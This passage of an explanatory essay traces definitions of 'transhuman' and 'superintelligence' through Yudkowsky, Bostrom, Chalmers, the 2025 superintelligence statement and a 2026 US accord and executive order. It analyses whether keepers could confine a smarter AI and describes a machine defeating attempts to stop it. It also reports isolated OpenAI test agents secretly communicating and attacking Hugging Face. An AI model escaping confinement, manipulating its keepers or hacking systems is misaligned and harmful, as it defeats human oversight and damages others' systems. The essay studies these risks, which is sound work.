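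"Humans are not secure" is a claim about the second step. It treats the keepers as part of the barrier, so the outcome depends on the confined mind's ability to influence them. The speaker is also thinking of a mind "both faster and better than a human", so the claim doesn't cover every machine that some definition calls transhuman. Yudkowsky played the confined AI in two role-plays in 2002 and called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". When a human plays the AI, a win can show that human ability was enough to make a particular guard give in, but neither a win nor a loss can show what a transhuman mind would do.

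The second step needs different support under each definition of the threshold. If the threshold is speed, the first step establishes that the mind does more thinking than a person can in the same hour. This advantage is decisive if the people confining it must react as it runs, but not if they can pause the machine and check its work at leisure. They could also use an equally fast AI as a guard, but then they would have to worry about the guard too. If they trust the guard because its goals are good, they have already solved, at least for that machine, the problem they hoped confinement would let them avoid.

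The case against confinement needs the least extra support under Bostrom's definition, which is based on breadth. A mind that is much smarter than the best people in practically every field will probably be ahead in whichever field the barrier depends on. But that field could be one of the exceptions that "practically every" permits. Bostrom also compares the machine with individual brains, while its keepers would work as a team with tools, records and as much time as they chose.

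A mind with a high total, as in Brown's definition, is ahead of each keeper in at least one field, but the total doesn't show which. The uneven mind from the earlier comparison was strong in three fields out of ten. If the barrier depends on one field, and each of the ten is equally likely, the mind has a 30 percent chance of being strong in it. If the barrier depends on two fields, the chance is 53 percent when strength in either is enough to get past it and 7 percent when both are needed. The mind's total is the same in all three cases. Keepers who have tested the machine in each field don't have to guess, because they can use its ability profile and ignore the total.

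If the threshold is computing capacity, even the first step is in doubt, because the ordinary upload on a mostly idle nanocomputer exceeds her keepers only in hardware. Capacity does decide the outcome when the barrier is encryption, which protects a secret with a key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If testing each one took a single operation, the one-kilogram nanocomputer in Yudkowsky's glossary would need about 11 billion years to try them all, and the smallest Power on the scale would need less than ten minutes. But a 256-bit key, which is hardly any harder for the keepers to use, would take that Power about 6 × 10³³ years. Encryption can therefore hold against any hardware anyone has proposed, unless somebody finds a mathematical shortcut, which takes ability as well as capacity.

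| Definition | What the first step establishes | What the second step still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More thought in each outside hour | Evidence that the keepers must respond while the machine runs, or can't afford to pause it |
| Breadth | A lead over the best people in nearly every field | Evidence that the deciding field isn't an exception, and that the lead outweighs the keepers' numbers, tools and time |
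| Total ability | A lead over each keeper in at least one unnamed field | Evidence that the barrier depends on a field in which the machine is strong |
| Computing capacity | More hardware, and possibly no greater ability | Evidence that the machine turns its capacity into an ability, and that the barrier depends on that ability |

The argument doesn't show that a machine below the threshold is safe to confine. Yudkowsky's speaker said only that a sealed box "might work" for a dumber-than-human AI. Builders can accidentally leave a flaw in a barrier, and a machine can come across it without being smarter than they are. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents that were meant to be isolated from one another managed to communicate in July 2026, and that about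 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that containment can fail well below superintelligence.

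## What became of these definitions in later books, research and policy?

List members used two words for machines above the human level, "transhuman" and "superintelligence". "Transhuman" largely dropped out of use for machines, while "superintelligence" spread to academic philosophy, popular books, a petition and finally a US executive order, and its meaning changed as it spread.

### The decline of "transhuman"

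Yudkowsky's own vocabulary shows the change. His 2001 glossary had entries for both "transhuman" and "superintelligence". In 2025 he and Nate Soares, president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page of the book's online supplement, lists "smarter-than-human AI", "superhuman AI" and "superintelligence" as their terms for AI above the human level, but doesn't list "transhuman".

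Other writers had used different terms earlier. Muehlhauser (2012) wrote about "human-level AI" in a survey of the field's arguments. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the stage after human level "superhuman-level machine intelligence".

In 2007, J. Storrs Hall explained his own choice of term by saying that "transhuman" already referred to enhanced people. Bostrom explains why he gave up "singularity". He writes that people had used the word "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had picked up techno-utopian associations. He doesn't mention "transhuman" in that complaint, so it can't explain why that word declined too.

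### Chalmers's plus signs

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, took up Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He replaced the disputed words with three levels:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average person.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

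These levels leave no gaps, because a machine only slightly better than the best human is already an AI+, and every AI++ is also an AI+. Chalmers also specifies whom the machine must surpass, which Yudkowsky's comparison with Einstein left unclear.

All three definitions use people or animals as the standard, but the argument goes from each level to the next. Its first premise is that there will be AI. The other two are that AI+ will soon follow AI, and AI++ will soon follow AI+, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. Separating the premises makes it easier to locate a disagreement. Max More accepted that there would be AI but doubted that AI++ would follow soon.

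Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ relies on the idea that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. For Yudkowsky's loop, this means that each round of improvement must add at least as much as the one before. Finney's worry about search problems is a reason to doubt this.

The comparison with a mouse is also ambiguous. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some scale and the most intelligent person scores 150. AI++ starts at 299 if "as far beyond" refers to the difference between the scores, and at 22,500 if it refers to the ratio. Chalmers's levels therefore still need the scale that Brown and Finney couldn't find.

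### Bostrom changes his wording

Bostrom's book contains two general definitions of superintelligence. One is on page 22, in a passage that the discussion notes *Superintelligence Reading Group* also cover. The other introduces his chapter on kinds of superintelligence, and Wilks (2019) quotes it in a critical lecture. The table compares both with the 1997 paper.

| | Paper, 1997 | Book, page 22 | Book, chapter on forms |
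|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | "much smarter than" | "greatly exceeds" | "greatly outperform" |
| Standard | "the best human brains" | The performance of "humans" | "the best current human minds" |
| Breadth | "practically every field" | "virtually all domains of interest" | "many very general cognitive domains" |
| Abilities named | Scientific creativity, general wisdom, social skills | None | None |

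The book's definition is based on performance, as was the one in Bostrom's 1998 FAQ entry, while the paper's is based on how smart the machine is. A fast mind can therefore qualify more easily under the book's definition.

The page 22 definition drops the word "best". Taken literally, it might include a machine that greatly exceeds ordinary people but not the leading specialists. The later wording restores "best" and adds "current", which fixes the standard at the time of writing. A machine would therefore still count as superintelligent if people enhanced themselves and caught up with it.

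The change in breadth matters most. If there were twenty general domains, a machine far ahead of everyone in twelve and worse than most people in the other eight could satisfy "many", but not "virtually all" or "practically every". Wilks explains that the definition needs several domains because computers have long outdone people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess, and notes that Bostrom concedes the wording is vague.

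Without the list of abilities, readers can no longer be sure that social skills count. This makes the definition less useful for thinking about confinement, because a machine would need social skills to persuade the people confining it to release it.

### Speed, collective and quality

In 1998 Bostrom had divided superintelligence into weak and strong. The book has three forms instead.

"Speed superintelligence" is a new name for the older idea of weak superintelligence. Pablo's wiki entry *Speed superintelligence*, which cites the book, defines it as an intelligence that can do what "a typical human mind" can do, but much faster. An upload of an average person running at a thousand times normal speed clearly fits this definition, but it remains doubtful whether the upload meets the book's general definitions.

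The 1998 definition of strong superintelligence required a mind to be both fast and qualitatively better than a human one. A quality superintelligence must still be qualitatively better, but it need not be faster than a person. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes it as able to do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, just as people can do things other animals can't. The qualifier "in practice" makes this consistent with Bostrom's earlier argument that people could in principle simulate such a mind with pencil and paper.

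A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and has no counterpart in the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence. In 1997 Bostrom had excluded companies and the scientific community partly because they "are not intellects". By 2014 he allowed a group to qualify if it performed vastly better than any existing thinking system across many general domains. Today's companies still don't qualify, now because they don't perform well enough, but a future company with a million well-organized uploads might.

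*Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms to ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. The forms help with different tasks. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once might find it only slightly sooner. The guide suggests that a comparable fast mind could do any task at least as well as a collective, since it doesn't have to divide the work or spend time communicating.

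How much a collective gains from extra members is uncertain. One reader in the guide's discussion claimed that important discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. If so, total output barely changed. The reader blamed poor organization, saying scientists can't keep up with one another's work. A graphene researcher replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The experiment behind the Nobel Prize for graphene had been fairly simple, but a publishable one a few years later required several layered materials, aligned and cleaned with extreme care.

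If organization is the obstacle, one very fast mind might avoid it, but if the remaining problems are harder, all three forms of superintelligence will face them. The figures alone don't show which explanation is right, and they depend on what counts as an important discovery.

Bostrom also distinguishes a system's direct reach, what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, what it can do by first building something else. He thinks the three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. Stross had described a similar path in 1998, from the weak kind to the strong. The time a system takes to produce the other forms still matters to its builders. If a fast mind needs a year, measured in the outside world, to design a better one, they have a year in which pausing it would help.

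The terms "strong" and "weak" superintelligence survived elsewhere with different meanings. In a wiki entry on superintelligence, TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala repeat Bostrom's 1997 definition word for word. But they use "strong" for a superintelligence whose architecture differs from the human brain's, and "weak" for one developed from humans, for example by copying a brain or by genetic engineering. Because this classifies minds by origin, a genetically engineered person whose thinking was both much faster and better in kind would be strong in Bostrom's old sense but weak in the wiki's. A reader who took the wiki's "weak" to mean only faster would underestimate her abilities.

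### Does a dangerous machine have to be good at everything?

Good required his machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, an essay posted on the LessWrong forum before Bostrom's book appeared, accepts that this would be enough for a machine to transform or destroy the human future, but argues that it isn't necessary. In the essay's example, a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything except fine cooking could still cure cancer or conquer the earth.

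That example counts against Good's "all", but Bostrom's "practically every" already permits an exception. In a second, more damaging example, a machine tries to get as many paper clips as possible and defeats every attempt to stop it through "trickiness and guile", yet it can't prepare cheesecake or understand why the comedian Benny Hill is funny. Such a machine might be far ahead of people only in planning, deception and engineering. It would still be fatal, even though it would fail any test of breadth.

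The essay also rejects self-improvement as the criterion. An AI that improved itself but stayed below the human level wouldn't be the concern, while one built far above that level would be, even if it couldn't improve itself. AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure that scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across all possible environments, but nobody can compute the score exactly. Even a good approximation would only show which agents are smarter by that measure.

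The essay's criterion is "whether an AI can outwit us when its goals are pitted against ours". An airport train that takes a passenger to the wrong terminal and a virus that spreads through a population both thwart people's goals without outwitting anyone. Neither pursues complex goals in a complex environment.

This criterion is closer to what keepers need to know than any total score, but it is harder to apply in advance. A machine might fool one tired guard and fail against a security team with complete records, so "us" has to mean particular people with particular safeguards. Builders also can't wait for a decisive result, because a machine that had outwitted them would no longer be under their control. They would have to test planning, deception and computer intrusion separately, in exercises where a loss does no harm. The criterion also covers only loss of control, so it does not cover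 a program that does what its user wants by helping a terrorist design a disease.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the essay's position but keep a broad test. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* defines "superhuman AI" as AI that has whatever "spark of generality" separates humans from chimpanzees and is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and finding out what is true. It may be only "mildly smarter than top humans", and top humans may still beat it at a few tasks. This threshold is considerably lower than the one from 2001, when even weak transhumanity required a lead like Einstein's over an average person.

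They set a very high threshold for superintelligence, assuming that neither individuals nor "real-world groups of humans" can compete with such an AI in any practically important domain. Unlike Bostrom's definitions, this wording covers a team of people guarding the AI as well as each person in it. It also almost settles whether people could confine a superintelligence, because confinement is a practically important domain and a machine that people could reliably confine wouldn't meet the definition. The dispute is then about whether anyone will build a machine that meets it.

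Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI would have to be superintelligent to cause human extinction. They call superintelligence "plausibly overkill", and their book describes a takeover that begins with AIs only weakly smarter than people. Such a story can show how a smaller lead might be enough, but not how likely that is. If they are right, a laboratory could keep a promise to stop just short of superintelligence and still build an AI capable of causing human extinction.

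### A call for prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, released a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's early count showed almost 65,000 signatories, including eight Nobel laureates, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

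The sentence contains no definition, but a paragraph of context above it describes the goal of many AI companies as superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's 1997 definition but adds an ambiguity. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and a machine could pass the first test long before the second.

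People who sign the statement ask for a prohibition, presumably from governments, but make no promise about their own work. The signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and signing does not require them to resign or stop what they are doing. Critics could accuse them of inconsistency if they later helped to build a superintelligence, though the two sides would soon be arguing about whether the machine counted as one.

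A vague word may have helped such different people to sign, but a law would need a more exact definition. A prohibition on development has to apply before the machine exists, when nobody can test whether it outperforms people. Officials would need a warning sign they could measure earlier, such as the computing power used in training, but that is a poor guide to ability. A prohibition that followed the context paragraph closely would also permit the paper-clip machine, because that machine isn't better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

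### An accord and an executive order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Despite the title, the commitments apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The quoted text includes no definition of super intelligence and sets no level of ability that a model must reach. Each company undertakes to have four layers of control:

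- "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models", especially for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems
- "an independent external auditor or evaluator"
- "an independent committee of the board of directors" that receives the reports

The internal controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This commitment rules out an action rather than a level of intelligence, so people can check compliance without agreeing on what superintelligence is. If a company's model breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the first company's controls have failed, whether or not the model is superintelligent.

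Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The external audits may also vary in strictness because, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

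A signatory could still face legal consequences indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that regulators or private parties might sue a company that broke its public commitments for unfair or deceptive practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act against a publicly traded company if its conduct amounted to a material misrepresentation to investors. Customers might write the four layers into contracts, and courts might come to treat them as reasonable care, which could affect companies that never signed. Each of these outcomes would require someone to bring a case or demand a contract.

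On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which does contain a definition. It instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to the order's text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Programs that recommend films meet that definition, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal* (2026) summarizes as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

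The order therefore has no threshold. According to its text, the new name better reflects the promise of these technologies and how quickly they are becoming more capable. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump had also objected to the old name, telling the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Anyone who applied the federal meaning to the 2025 statement would read it as a demand to ban nearly all AI software.

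A more specific definition may follow. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose one for legislation and assess whether it should modify or replace the legal definition of AI. The White House doesn't appear to have published a proposal. According to Arnold & Porter, the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will become public, and only Congress can change the statute.

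Trump has also tried to spread the term beyond the government. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that he announced the SEC would soon make it mandatory. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. A binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge. If it took effect under the current definition, a company might have to describe software that recommends films as super intelligence when reporting to investors.
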